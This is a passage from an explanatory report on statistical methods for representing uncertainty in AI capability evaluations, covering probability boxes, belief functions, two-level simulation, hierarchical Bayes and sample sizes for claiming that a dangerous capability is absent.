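| 2 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.0008 | 0.067 |

The analyst should calculate the extremes rather than search for them at random. If a computer drew μ and σ uniformly from their intervals, only about one draw in 270 would give a probability above 0.80, so a short simulation could easily miss the upper end. In work on engineering reliability, Faes (2025) reports that sampling within intervals dramatically underestimates the worst case and wastes a lot of computing time. Random draws can also produce impossible combinations, such as a minimum above the maximum when their intervals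 overlap.

### Reading a box vertically and horizontally

An assessor with a fixed limit in mind needs to read the box vertically, as in the table of thresholds, by picking a ratio and finding bounds on the probability of exceeding it. To find out how much the most-helped users gain, the assessor needs to read the box horizontally, by picking a probability and finding bounds on the ratio. At a cumulative probability of 0.95, the edges are at 1.6 and 5.4, so the ratio that only one user in 20 exceeds is somewhere between those values.

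The slant of the edges shows variability. If every user had the same ratio, both edges would be vertical, and the more users differ, the more gradually the edges climb. The horizontal distance between the edges shows the analyst's ignorance of the distribution, and would be zero if the analyst knew it exactly. Ferson explained this distinction between variability and ignorance to the US government's biosecurity advisory board in a 2014 presentation, *Uncertainty*, calling ignorance "incertitude".

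An analyst could instead merge the two by treating μ as random, with every value from 0.05 to 0.40 equally likely. With σ fixed at 0.15, this gives a probability of 0.34 that a user's ratio exceeds 2. The true share of users who double their output could be anything from 5% to 75% with that σ, but a reader would naturally take the 0.34 to mean that about a third do.

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argue that risk analysts should treat ignorance and variability separately. Analysts usually do this with second-order (two-level) Monte Carlo simulation, but the paper argues that this method often requires assumptions that no one can justify. *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) makes the stronger claim that, if probabilities are interpreted as frequencies, Monte Carlo methods cannot carry partial ignorance through a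 calculation at all.

A Bayesian, for whom a probability can express a degree of belief, can reasonably answer that 0.34 is coherent for one randomly chosen user. But as with the system that either always or never succeeds at a break-in, a probability that suits one case is a poor guide to many. Among 10,000 users, the number with a ratio above 2 could be about 500 or about 7,500.

### What more participants would change

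The bounds on μ in the example combine sampling error with an allowance for model error. The 36 participants had a mean logarithm of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√36, or 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval for μ is 0.225 ± 0.05. The same data give a 95% interval for σ of about 0.12 to 0.20, which the analyst rounds outwards to 0.1 and 0.2.

The rest of the width comes from a judgement about bias. The exercises are stand-ins for the real task, and the participants had little practice with the AI system, so the analyst assumes the trial could have overstated or understated uplift by a factor of up to 1.33. This factor is 0.125 on the logarithmic scale, which widens the interval for μ from 0.175–0.275 to 0.05–0.40.

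An analyst can widen any box in this way. If the measured value is wrong by at most b, the analyst moves the left edge left by b and the right edge right by b. This works even if the error varies between users, as long as it never exceeds b. The two shifts need not be equal. If the analyst is confident that the trial can only have understated uplift, for example because participants used the AI system clumsily, the analyst should move only the right edge.

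The next table shows how the interval for P(ratio > 2) changes with more participants and with a smaller allowance for bias, assuming that the estimates stay the same and that the measured spread reflects real differences between users.

| Trial | μ | σ | P(ratio > 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 participants | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.006 to 0.84 |
| 144 participants | 0.075 to 0.375 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.71 |
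| Unlimited participants | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| 36 participants, half the bias allowance | 0.11 to 0.34 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.64 |
| 36 participants, no bias | 0.175 to 0.275 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

Even with an unlimited number of participants, the interval would be only about a third narrower. It would still run from 0.09 to 0.63, entirely because of the bias allowance. Halving that allowance narrows the interval slightly more than quadrupling the number of participants. An evaluator with money for one follow-up study might therefore do better to check the stand-in exercises against a more realistic task than to repeat the trial with a larger group.

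The slant would remain even if the analyst knew both parameters exactly, because users would still differ.

### Building a box directly from data

The example assumes that uplift is log-normal. An analyst who doesn't want to assume a shape can build the box directly from the observations.

If each observation is an interval, the analyst sorts the lower ends and counts them up to form the left edge of the box, then does the same with the upper ends to form the right edge. For example, if graders disagree about some exercises, the ratios for five participants might be 0.8–1.2, 1.0–1.5, 1.1–2.4, 1.6–2.6 and 2.2–3.5. Only the last is certain to exceed 2, but the third and fourth might, so the share of these participants with a ratio above 2 is between one fifth and three fifths.

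The mean is just as easy to bound. It lies between 1.34, the average of the lower ends, and 2.24, the average of the upper ends. Other statistics take more work, because their extreme values can come from mixtures of upper and lower ends. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) describes algorithms for the variance, percentiles and confidence limits of interval data.

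Interval data also make unfinished work simple to handle. If someone takes two hours on an exercise with the AI system but has not finished a comparable one after eight hours without it, the ratio of the two times is at least 4, with no upper limit unless the analyst can justify one. Recording the ratio as an interval from 4 to infinity shows this uncertainty, which a guess at the missing time would hide, but the right edge of the probability box then never reaches 1.

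These boxes describe only the people in the trial. To extend them to everyone else, the analyst can add a confidence band. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method raises and lowers the observed cumulative distribution by an amount D, stopping at 1 and 0. D depends only on the confidence level and the number of observations. In an example from Ferson and colleagues with 15 observations, D is 0.338 at 95% confidence. If 4 of 15 participants (27%) had a ratio above 2, the band would put the true share between 0 and 60%. With 100 observations, D falls to about 0.13.

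The band requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires independent observations from the same population. For interval data, the analyst adds D to the left edge and subtracts it from the right. With five participants, D is 0.56, and the probability interval for a ratio above 2 in the graders' example becomes 0 to 1. Adding participants can't make the band narrower than the box formed by the graders' disagreement.

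The band also does not limit how far the tails extend. With 15 observations, the right edge stops at 0.66, so up to 34% of the probability could lie above the highest value in the sample. This has little effect on estimates of the median but a large effect on estimates of the mean. In Ferson and colleagues' example, the upper bound on the mean rises linearly with the largest value the analyst considers possible, by about 3.4 for each increase of 10.

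Tindemans and Strbac, who study rare failures of electricity grids, offer a Bayesian alternative for small samples. Their method mixes the observed data with a completely uninformative box, which can count as one extra observation that might have fallen anywhere. With 4 of 15 participants above 2, the expected probability lies between 4/16 and 5/16, or 25% and 31%. This range is much narrower than the confidence band, which covers the entire distribution, because it concerns only the next user drawn from the population and does not yet include the method's own allowance for chance in the sample.

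### What the edges leave out

A probability box records only the edges of the credal set, the full set of distributions that the evidence leaves open, so it can admit distributions that the evidence excludes. In the uplift example, the probability of a ratio between 1.5 and 2 is at most F_high(2) − F_low(1.5), which is 0.98. It is at least the larger of zero and F_low(2) − F_high(1.5), which here is zero. The log-normal distributions that the analyst considered possible give a narrower range, from 0.10 to 0.47. An evaluator who reports a box should therefore also report any assumption about shape, so that an assessor can use it to answer questions about middle ranges.

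A box also can't represent a gap between estimates. A box around METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would include 40 hours, which none of the scoring rules produced, so a list is better for a few distinct alternatives. Boxes are more useful when there are too many alternatives to list, or when the result has to go into a further calculation.

### Is the truth sure to lie inside?

Writers on p-boxes often describe them as rigorous or guaranteed. A p-box is guaranteed to contain the truth only if its input bounds are certain to contain it. Ferson and colleagues state that the guarantee is "void" when the inputs are only 95% bounds.

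*Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations* (Chen and Ferson, 2025) presents an open-source software library for such calculations. It is less careful than the earlier report, describing a 95% Kolmogorov–Smirnov band as a rigorous object that encloses the true distribution. The earlier report is right on this point. Even if every assumption holds, about one in 20 of the bands that analysts construct at this level will fail to enclose the true distribution somewhere, so a probability box built from such a band also has a confidence level of 95%.

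Combining several such inputs weakens the claim further. The uplift example uses one 95% interval for μ and another for σ, so the confidence that both intervals contain the true values can be as low as 90%. With ten inputs, it can be as low as 50%. An analyst who wants 95% confidence overall has to start with wider intervals, such as a 99.5% interval for each of the ten inputs.

The bias allowance has no confidence level because it is a judgement. If the trial had understated uplift by a factor of 2, instead of the assumed maximum of 1.33, μ would be 0.526 and, with σ at 0.15, 93% of users would have a ratio above 2. That share is outside the interval of 0.006 to 0.84, and the trial data would not reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are common, according to research that Ferson and colleagues cite. When people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, they are wrong 20% to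 45% of the time.

The log-normal shape is also an input. One argument for it is that the product of many small, independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution. But uplift may depend mainly on one large factor, such as whether a user ever learns to ask good questions, in which case the distribution might have two peaks.

An analyst can test how much the assumed shape matters by dropping it. When only a quantity's mean and standard deviation are known, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that the quantity exceeds its mean by k or more to σ²/(σ² + k²). In the example, this raises the upper bound on the share of users with a ratio above 5 from 7% to 31%. For a ratio above 2, the interval widens to the full range from 0 to 1, so the example establishes nothing about doubling without the assumed shape.

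A probability box doesn't require a single fixed distribution to exist. Developers update AI systems and users learn, so the distribution of uplift may change from month to month. The box's bounds remain valid as long as the distribution stays between them.

### Are wide boxes useless?

Ferson and colleagues argue that the width of bounds like 0.006 to 0.84 does not matter if they are the tightest the evidence allows, or if they are narrow enough to support a decision. Many analysts object that such bounds are too wide to help anyone, but Ferson and colleagues consider wide bounds a drawback that analysts must accept to give an honest assessment.

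The first part of this reply goes too far, because bounds can be as tight as the evidence allows and still give an assessor no basis for a decision. Whether they do depends on the question. In the uplift example, the box gives almost no information about a twofold gain, but it shows that the AI system helps at least 60% of users and that no more than 6.7% gain more than fivefold. If the assessor is concerned only about gains above fivefold, the 6.7% bound could be enough for a decision. When the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, the decision depends on the losses from erring in either direction.

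The central distribution puts the share of users with more than a fivefold gain at 0.08%, or about 8 people in 10,000, but the probability box allows up to about 675 in 10,000. An assessor who received only the central figure would have no reason to suspect that the evidence was compatible with about 80 times as many such users.

A better objection is that the box discards information. Its upper bound of 0.84 is reached only if the sampling error and the bias are both at their limits in the same direction and σ is at its minimum. An analyst might reasonably consider that combination unlikely, but the box cannot represent it as less likely than the centre. Cautious analysts may also add a generous margin to every input, so that the final width reflects their caution more than the evidence.

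Reporting the central distribution inside the box, along with the source of each bound, partly answers this objection. The assessor can then see that 0.84 depends on a 1.33-fold bias and ask for evidence about that number. If the analyst has grounds for thinking a small bias is more likely than a large one, the report should include them, using a representation that can assign weights, such as a belief function.

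## Credal sets, belief functions and two-level simulation

A probability box summarises a credal set, the set of probability distributions consistent with the evidence. In the uplift example, the credal set contains every log-normal distribution with μ between 0.05 and 0.40 and σ between 0.1 and 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member assigns to it.

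### What a box loses

As the uplift example showed, a box can admit distributions that the evidence excludes. The box in that example allows the share of users with a ratio between 1.5 and 2 to be as high as 0.98, by a formula for any box given in *On the Connection Between Probability Boxes and Possibility Measures* (Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke, 2011). In the credal set, the highest share is 0.47, when σ is 0.1 and μ is midway between the logarithms of 1.5 and 2. The log-normal distributions in the set cannot bunch users more tightly because σ is at least 0.1.

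The box also loses the links between answers. Its upper bound on the share of users with a ratio above 2 is 0.84, which requires σ to be 0.1. Its upper bound on the share with a ratio above 5 is 0.067, which requires σ to be 0.2. In the distribution where 84% of users have a ratio above 2, only 0.14% have a ratio above 5. An assessor who treats the two upper bounds as a single worst case has combined two distributions that cannot both be true.

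Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, conclude that boxes work well for checking whether a quantity crosses a threshold, and much less well for checking whether it stays close to a reference value. A box is therefore better for checking a safety limit than for checking, for example, whether uplift in real use will be within 20% of the trial's figure.

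The drawback of a credal set is its size. For a quantity with ten possible outcomes, a full set of lower probabilities can take 1,022 numbers (2¹⁰ − 2), compared with 18 for a box. The set in the uplift example needs only four numbers and the word "log-normal" to define it.

### Belief and plausibility

A belief function puts weights on sets of possibilities instead of single outcomes. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, and one has a star while two are blank. Each of the other three could have a star or be blank.

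Each side has a weight of 1/6, so "star" gets 1/6, "no star" gets 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 goes to the set "star or no star", because nothing shows how to divide it. Belief in a claim is the total weight on sets that guarantee it, and plausibility is the total weight on sets that are compatible with it:

Bel(A) = sum of the weights of all sets contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of the weights of all sets that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

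For a star, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 comes entirely from the unseen sides. If the person had seen all six sides, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

Some evaluation data already have this form. In the earlier example, graders disagreed about five participants' exercises, so each participant's ratio was an interval. If each interval has a weight of 1/5, the belief that a participant's ratio exceeds 2 is 1/5 and the plausibility is 3/5.

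Lohn considers belief functions most useful when the evidence bears on the question only indirectly, as when a court knows how reliable a witness is but has no other evidence about the crime. Evaluators are often in that position. Suppose an AI system fails a dangerous task, and the assessor thinks there is a 60% chance the elicitation was good enough to make the failure conclusive. The assessor should put a weight of 0.6 on "cannot do it" and 0.4 on "can or cannot". The belief that the system can do the task is then 0, and the plausibility is 0.4. Reporting a 40% probability that the system can do it would mistakenly treat weak testing as evidence of capability.

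### From a triplet to one probability

For a yes-or-no question, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the evidence for the claim, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance. The three sum to one. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Turning a triplet into a single probability requires a further rule. Lohn uses C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. An analyst could instead divide the ignorance equally between the two answers, which gives 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12. Lohn's rule assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, and the equal split assumes that each unseen side is as likely to have a star as not, but nothing about the die supports one assumption over the other.

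| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.50 |

A single probability can hide how much evidence it is based on. Under Lohn's rule, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25, although the first describes someone with complete evidence and the second someone with almost none.

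Lohn applies this to a study of AI-caused extinction in which a "concerned" group gave a probability of 0.25 and a group of sceptics gave 0.001. Both groups could have had the same belief, 0.0005, if the concerned group's triplet was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against extinction and how much they didn't know. But this reconstruction depends on the C/(C + N) rule. If the uncertainty were instead split equally between the two outcomes, the same triplets would give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, which are only a factor of two apart. No one can recover a triplet from a probability alone, so Lohn sensibly advises asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a claim.

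### Two-level Monte Carlo

Two-level Monte Carlo simulation separates randomness from ignorance by giving each its own loop. In the uplift example, with σ fixed at 0.15 for simplicity, it works as follows:

1. The outer loop draws a value of μ from a distribution that describes the analyst's uncertainty about it.
2. The inner loop holds that μ fixed, draws 10,000 users' ratios from the log-normal distribution, and records their cumulative curve.
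3. The computer repeats both steps, perhaps 1,000 times, with a new μ each time.
4. The analyst compares the 1,000 curves at whatever threshold matters.

Each curve describes one possible population of users. Its slope shows how much users differ, and the spread between curves shows how uncertain the analyst is about the population. If every μ from 0.05 to 0.40 is equally likely, the share of users with a ratio above 2 ranges from 6% to 71% across the middle 90% of curves. Pooling all the draws would give only the average, 34%.

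The inner loop needs enough draws to keep simulation noise small. With 10,000 draws, the noise adds a standard error of at most half a percentage point to each curve's share. With 100 draws, it could add five points, and the analyst might mistake the noise for ignorance about the population.

A family of curves contains more information than a box. Every curve here is log-normal, so none puts more than about 32% of users between 1.5 and 2. The family also shows where most of the curves lie, while a box shows only its edges. But this extra information comes partly from the distribution in the outer loop. For example, an analyst who thinks small biases are more likely than large ones might give the bias a normal distribution, with the earlier limit of 0.125 at two standard deviations.

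| Uncertainty about μ | Middle 90% of shares above 2 | Average share | Chance that over 60% of users have a ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values from 0.05 to 0.40 equally likely | 6% to 71% | 34% | 17% |
| Normal, centred on 0.225 | 11% to 59% | 32% | 5% |

The averages barely differ, but the chance of a very high share falls by more than two thirds. The trial data cannot show which row is right, because the rows differ mainly in their assumptions about bias. Ferson and Ginzburg object to this kind of assumption.

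### Hierarchical Bayesian analysis

In a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, data help determine the distribution in the outer loop. Suppose a trial measures uplift on four tasks, and the base-10 logarithms of the uplift ratios are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, each with a standard error s of 0.10. The analyst sets up a model with three levels. At the first level, each measured result varies around that task's true uplift because of sampling error. At the second, the true uplifts vary around an overall mean, μ, with standard deviation τ. The third level consists of prior distributions for μ and τ.

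The four results have a variance of 0.024. Sampling error accounts for 0.010 of that, leaving about 0.014 for real differences between tasks, so τ is roughly 0.12. The analysis then moves each task's estimate towards the mean. The weight on the task's own result is

τ² / (τ² + s²) = 0.014 / 0.024 = 0.59

The highest ratio falls from 2.5 to 2.1, and the lowest rises from 1.12 to 1.33. This makes sense because the most extreme results in a small trial are probably partly due to luck.

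The analysis also separates the mean effect from the effect on a new task of the same kind, which assessors might confuse. The mean corresponds to a ratio of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.4. For a new task, the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.2. An assessor worried about an untested task needs the wider interval. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats τ as known, when four tasks leave considerable uncertainty about it.

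Software draws thousands of combinations of μ, τ and the task uplifts, with more probable combinations appearing more often. The analyst can use these draws as the outer loop of a two-level simulation. However, if all four tasks share the same bias, their results contain no information about its size, so the trial doesn't change the analyst's distribution for the bias, however many people took part.

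### How the representations relate

A family of curves without its weights is a credal set, or a sample from one. Keeping only the outer edges of that set gives a probability box.

An analyst can also turn any box into a belief function by cutting it into thin horizontal slices and treating each slice as an interval weighted by the slice's thickness. In the uplift example, a slice at a cumulative probability of 0.95 runs from 1.6 to 5.4.

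The reverse fails because different belief functions can have the same box. Suppose two participants' ratios lie in the intervals 1–4 and 2–3 in one trial, and in the intervals 1–3 and 2–4 in a second. The boxes are identical because the lower ends are 1 and 2 and the upper ends are 3 and 4 in both trials. But the belief for the range 2–3 is the share of participants whose intervals lie entirely within it, which is 1/2 in the first trial and 0 in the second.

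Credal sets are more general than belief functions. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the example of three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, where all anyone knows is that none has a probability above 1/2. They might be three possible causes of an AI system's failure. A credal set can represent this evidence, but no belief function can represent it exactly. If each event's plausibility is 1/2, the belief that one of the other two will happen must also be 1/2. Any of the events might have a probability of 0, so none can have a weight of its own, and each of the three pairs needs a weight of 1/2. The weights would then add up to 1.5, when they must add up to 1.

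These comparisons treat belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability. Destercke and colleagues note that Glenn Shafer, who developed much of the theory, saw belief as a measure in its own right. Lohn warns that the values may not work as bounds after an analyst combines conflicting expert judgments.

### One distribution or many?

Many Bayesians would use a single precise distribution for all of this uncertainty. One of their arguments, from coherence, is that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that together lose money whatever happens. Lower and upper probabilities can also avoid sure losses, but the philosopher Adam Elga argued that they permit another mistake. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bookmaker offers two bets, one after the other, on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses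 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other has the reverse payoffs. A person whose probability of heads runs from 0 to 1 may refuse each bet, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could prevent this, but later acknowledged that at least one does.

A precise distribution is also easier to update. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if an AI system has a dangerous capability as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a prior probability of 0.1 becomes 0.53. If the analyst updates each distribution in the credal set separately, an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.53 to 0.99. But an interval from 0 to 1 stays at 0 to 1, even if the evidence is much stronger. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Peter Walley answered that total ignorance is a poor starting point in practice, and that priors close to it can still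 lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise probabilities.

New information can even widen an interval. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. An observer who can't tell which side is heads, and has no evidence about whether the statement is true, gives heads a probability of 1/2. The observer then sees the coin land with the statement facing up. It has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so the observer's probability of heads now runs from 0 to 1. The wider interval is defensible, though it looks absurd, because what the observer can infer from seeing the statement depends entirely on whether it is true.

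Forecasters also have long practice in giving precise probabilities and comparing them with outcomes. If events that a forecaster rates at 20% happen half the time, the forecaster can correct the error. An interval from 0 to 1 can never be wrong, so forecasters can't learn from comparing it with outcomes. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, but suggests that it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true.

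Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that a flat prior does not represent ignorance. Suppose an analyst knows only that an AI system makes people between one and five times as fast. If every speedup in that range is equally likely, there is a 75% probability that the system more than doubles their speed. The analyst could also describe the effect as the fraction of the original time that people need, which lies between 0.2 and 1. If every fraction in that range is equally likely, the probability is 37.5%. The change of units halved the answer, although the analyst knew the same thing in both cases. The set of all distributions over the range gives a probability interval from 0 to 1 in either unit.

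A Bayesian can answer that the choice of scale should reflect what the analyst knows, and that precise distributions can distinguish strong evidence from weak. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves the probability of heads from 0.50 to about 0.505. For a coin that no one has tossed, with every bias equally likely, one head moves it from 0.50 to 0.67. But the analyst still has to assume a flat prior for the untossed coin. Bayesians often try several priors to see how much the choice matters, which in effect uses a small credal set.

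The Bayesian case is most convincing when data can correct a poor prior, as they can for sampling error in a trial of reasonable size. It is much weaker for the bias allowance in the uplift example, because the analyst could not tell from the trial that they had chosen the wrong distribution.

### Pearl's objections to belief functions

Pearl, a computer scientist, accepts that belief functions match the way people summarise evidence, but objects to using them for general knowledge and for updating. If an AI system completes a task with probability 0.9 when it has internet access and 0.7 when it doesn't, its chance of success must be at least 0.7, even if no one knows whether it will have access. In an example with the same numbers, Pearl shows that the usual way of writing such rules as belief functions gives a belief of only 0.63, the product of 0.9 and 0.7.

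Updating can also produce a single probability when the evidence supports only a range. In a well-known puzzle, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer who knows the answer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and no one knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty is therefore between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule, the standard method for updating a belief function, gives exactly 1/2. It gives the same answer whichever of the other two the jailer names, so the belief that the first prisoner is guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. A rule by Fagin and Halpern gives the correct bounds, but analysts can't use it to process evidence one piece at a time.

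Pearl argues that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. The die's belief of 1/6 is the chance of rolling the one side known to have a star. Assessors usually need to know how likely harm is, whether or not anyone can prove it. If no one has tested an AI system, the belief that it has any given dangerous capability may be 0, and an assessor who looked only at belief would treat the system as safe.

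These objections matter less if an evaluator reports belief and plausibility together and does no further calculation with them. An assessor who expects to update the result should ask for the underlying credal set.

### Matching the representation to the evidence

| Evidence | Suitable representation |
|---|---|
| Many comparable results, such as repeated runs on similar tasks | A single distribution, from a hierarchical analysis if the results fall into groups |
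| Differences between users, plus data on the parameters that describe them | A family of curves from two-level simulation |
| Limits on the parameters of a known family of distributions | A credal set, reported as the limits and the name of the family |
| Limits on a quantity of unknown shape, for comparison with a threshold | A probability box |
| Results known only as ranges, or a test that may not have worked | Belief and plausibility |

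Most evaluations produce more than one kind of evidence. In the uplift trial, the 36 participants provide data on sampling error but none on bias. The analyst can therefore use a distribution for the sampling error and an interval for the bias, and repeat the Bayesian calculation at several points in that interval. With σ still at 0.15, the results are:

| Assumed bias | Share of users with a ratio above 2 | 95% credible interval |
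|---|---|---|
| Trial overstated uplift by a factor of 1.33 | 9% | 5% to 16% |
| No bias | 31% | 20% to 43% |
| Trial understated uplift by a factor of 1.33 | 63% | 50% to 74% |

A larger trial could narrow the credible intervals but not the differences between rows. If an assessor later learns that the trial can only have understated uplift, they can discard the top row without asking for a new analysis.

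## Independence between test runs and between experts

All of these representations can mislead if the analyst overcounts the evidence, for example by treating ten runs of one task as if they were runs of ten different tasks. Similarly, five experts who have read the same report may together know little more than one of them. Overcounting is most dangerous when an evaluator claims that an AI system cannot do something harmful, because that claim usually rests on many failed attempts, which may all have failed for the same reason.

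### Claims that a capability is absent

One success proves that an AI system can do a task, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore replace "cannot" with a claim about rates. The evaluator chooses a threshold p₀ for the success rate, runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The results support the claim that the true rate is below p₀ if a system with a rate of exactly p₀ would rarely do so badly:

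P(k or fewer successes in n trials, if p = p₀) ≤ 0.05

With no successes, the left side is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For a threshold of 1%, 299 failures in a row are enough, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Equivalently, no success in 300 independent runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. This bound is approximately 3/n.

The evaluator also needs enough trials to support a claim that the success rate is below 1% when that claim is true. If the real rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one success in 300 trials, which would leave the claim unsupported. With 473 trials, the claim can be supported despite one success, and the chance of supporting it rises to 92%. Fifty trials can't show that the rate is below 1%, because even 50 failures give an upper bound of 5.8%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative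 results had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the policy claims made alongside them.

A sequential version of the test lets the evaluator stop early. After each trial, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the results are under a low success rate, such as 0.1%, than under the 1% threshold. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009 (0.999/0.99), and each success divides it by 10. To keep the same 5% error rate and 92% chance of supporting a true claim, the evaluator declares the capability absent if the ratio reaches 18.4 and abandons the claim if it falls to 0.084. An AI system that never succeeds passes after 322 trials instead of 473, which is 32% fewer, but a single success raises the number to 578. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

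The stopping rule has to be part of the design. An evaluator who repeated the ordinary test until the system passed would wrongly clear a system with a 1% success rate at least 7.5% of the time, instead of 5%.

Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If an AI system is at the threshold for ten capabilities and the ten tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly indicate that a capability is absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by ten, which raises the requirement from 299 consecutive failures to 528 for each capability. It works no matter how the ten results depend on one another. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less demanding correction, the Simes correction, but it can fail under some kinds of dependence.

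### Thirty tasks with ten runs each

Evaluators testing for one dangerous capability are more likely to have 30 tasks and run each ten times than to have 300 different tasks. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, and the within-task correlation ρ measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result.

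With m runs per task, the variance of the overall success rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 runs then provide as much information as about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 5%.

| Within-task correlation | Design effect | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
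|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.77 | 7.9 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave most of their AI agents each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information. The lowest value was on the hardest GAIA questions, for an agent that got only 6.6% of them right. This is at most weak evidence for using a lower correlation for absence claims, because it comes from one agent on 26 questions and 6.6% is still far from zero.

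The effective number of runs is an approximation, because the exact bound depends on how success rates vary between tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 5.0% if the AI system solves a few tasks about half the time and never solves the rest. It is 3.4% if the success rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates between 0 and 1. The design effect therefore gives a figure near the worst case, which is reasonable for a safety claim.

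Adding tasks reduces uncertainty much more than repeating the same tasks. With the same correlation, 150 tasks run twice each would lower the bound to 1.5%. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical variances, dividing 400 runs evenly among 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among ten.

### Why failures cannot reveal the correlation

An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from 300 failures, because the correlation is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks, and identical results have no variance. We would expect 300 failures from a system with a very low success rate on every task. We might well also see them from a system that can reliably solve 5% of such tasks, since there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the tasks it can solve are among the 30 tested.

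Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study the same problem in safety engineering, where the rare event is a failure of software such as a nuclear plant's protection system. For an absence claim, the rare event is a success by the AI system. Their statistical model has two parameters: x, the rate of the event, and λ, the probability that one event is immediately followed by another. The probability of seeing no events in n runs is

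(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If x is 1% and the runs are independent (λ = x), the probability of no events in 300 runs is 4.9%. With the same x, the probability rises to 22% if λ is 0.5 and to 99% if λ is 1. When λ is 1, adding more runs does not change the probability.

Suppose an assessor gives even a small probability to positive dependence between runs. Salako and Zhao also prove that the lowest confidence in the safety claim consistent with those beliefs can rise at first, but eventually falls towards zero as uneventful runs accumulate.

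In a simplified example, an assessor gives 60% probability to a success rate of 0.1% with independent runs, 35% to a rate of 2% with independent runs, and 5% to a rate of 2% with runs that all end the same way. After 300 failures, the assessor's confidence in the lower rate is 90%, but after 3,000 it is only 38%. Even a system with a 0.1% success rate would probably have succeeded by then, so the unbroken series of failures suggests that all the runs share one outcome. The effect depends on ruling out a success rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which it is much weaker when the assessor allows for that possibility.

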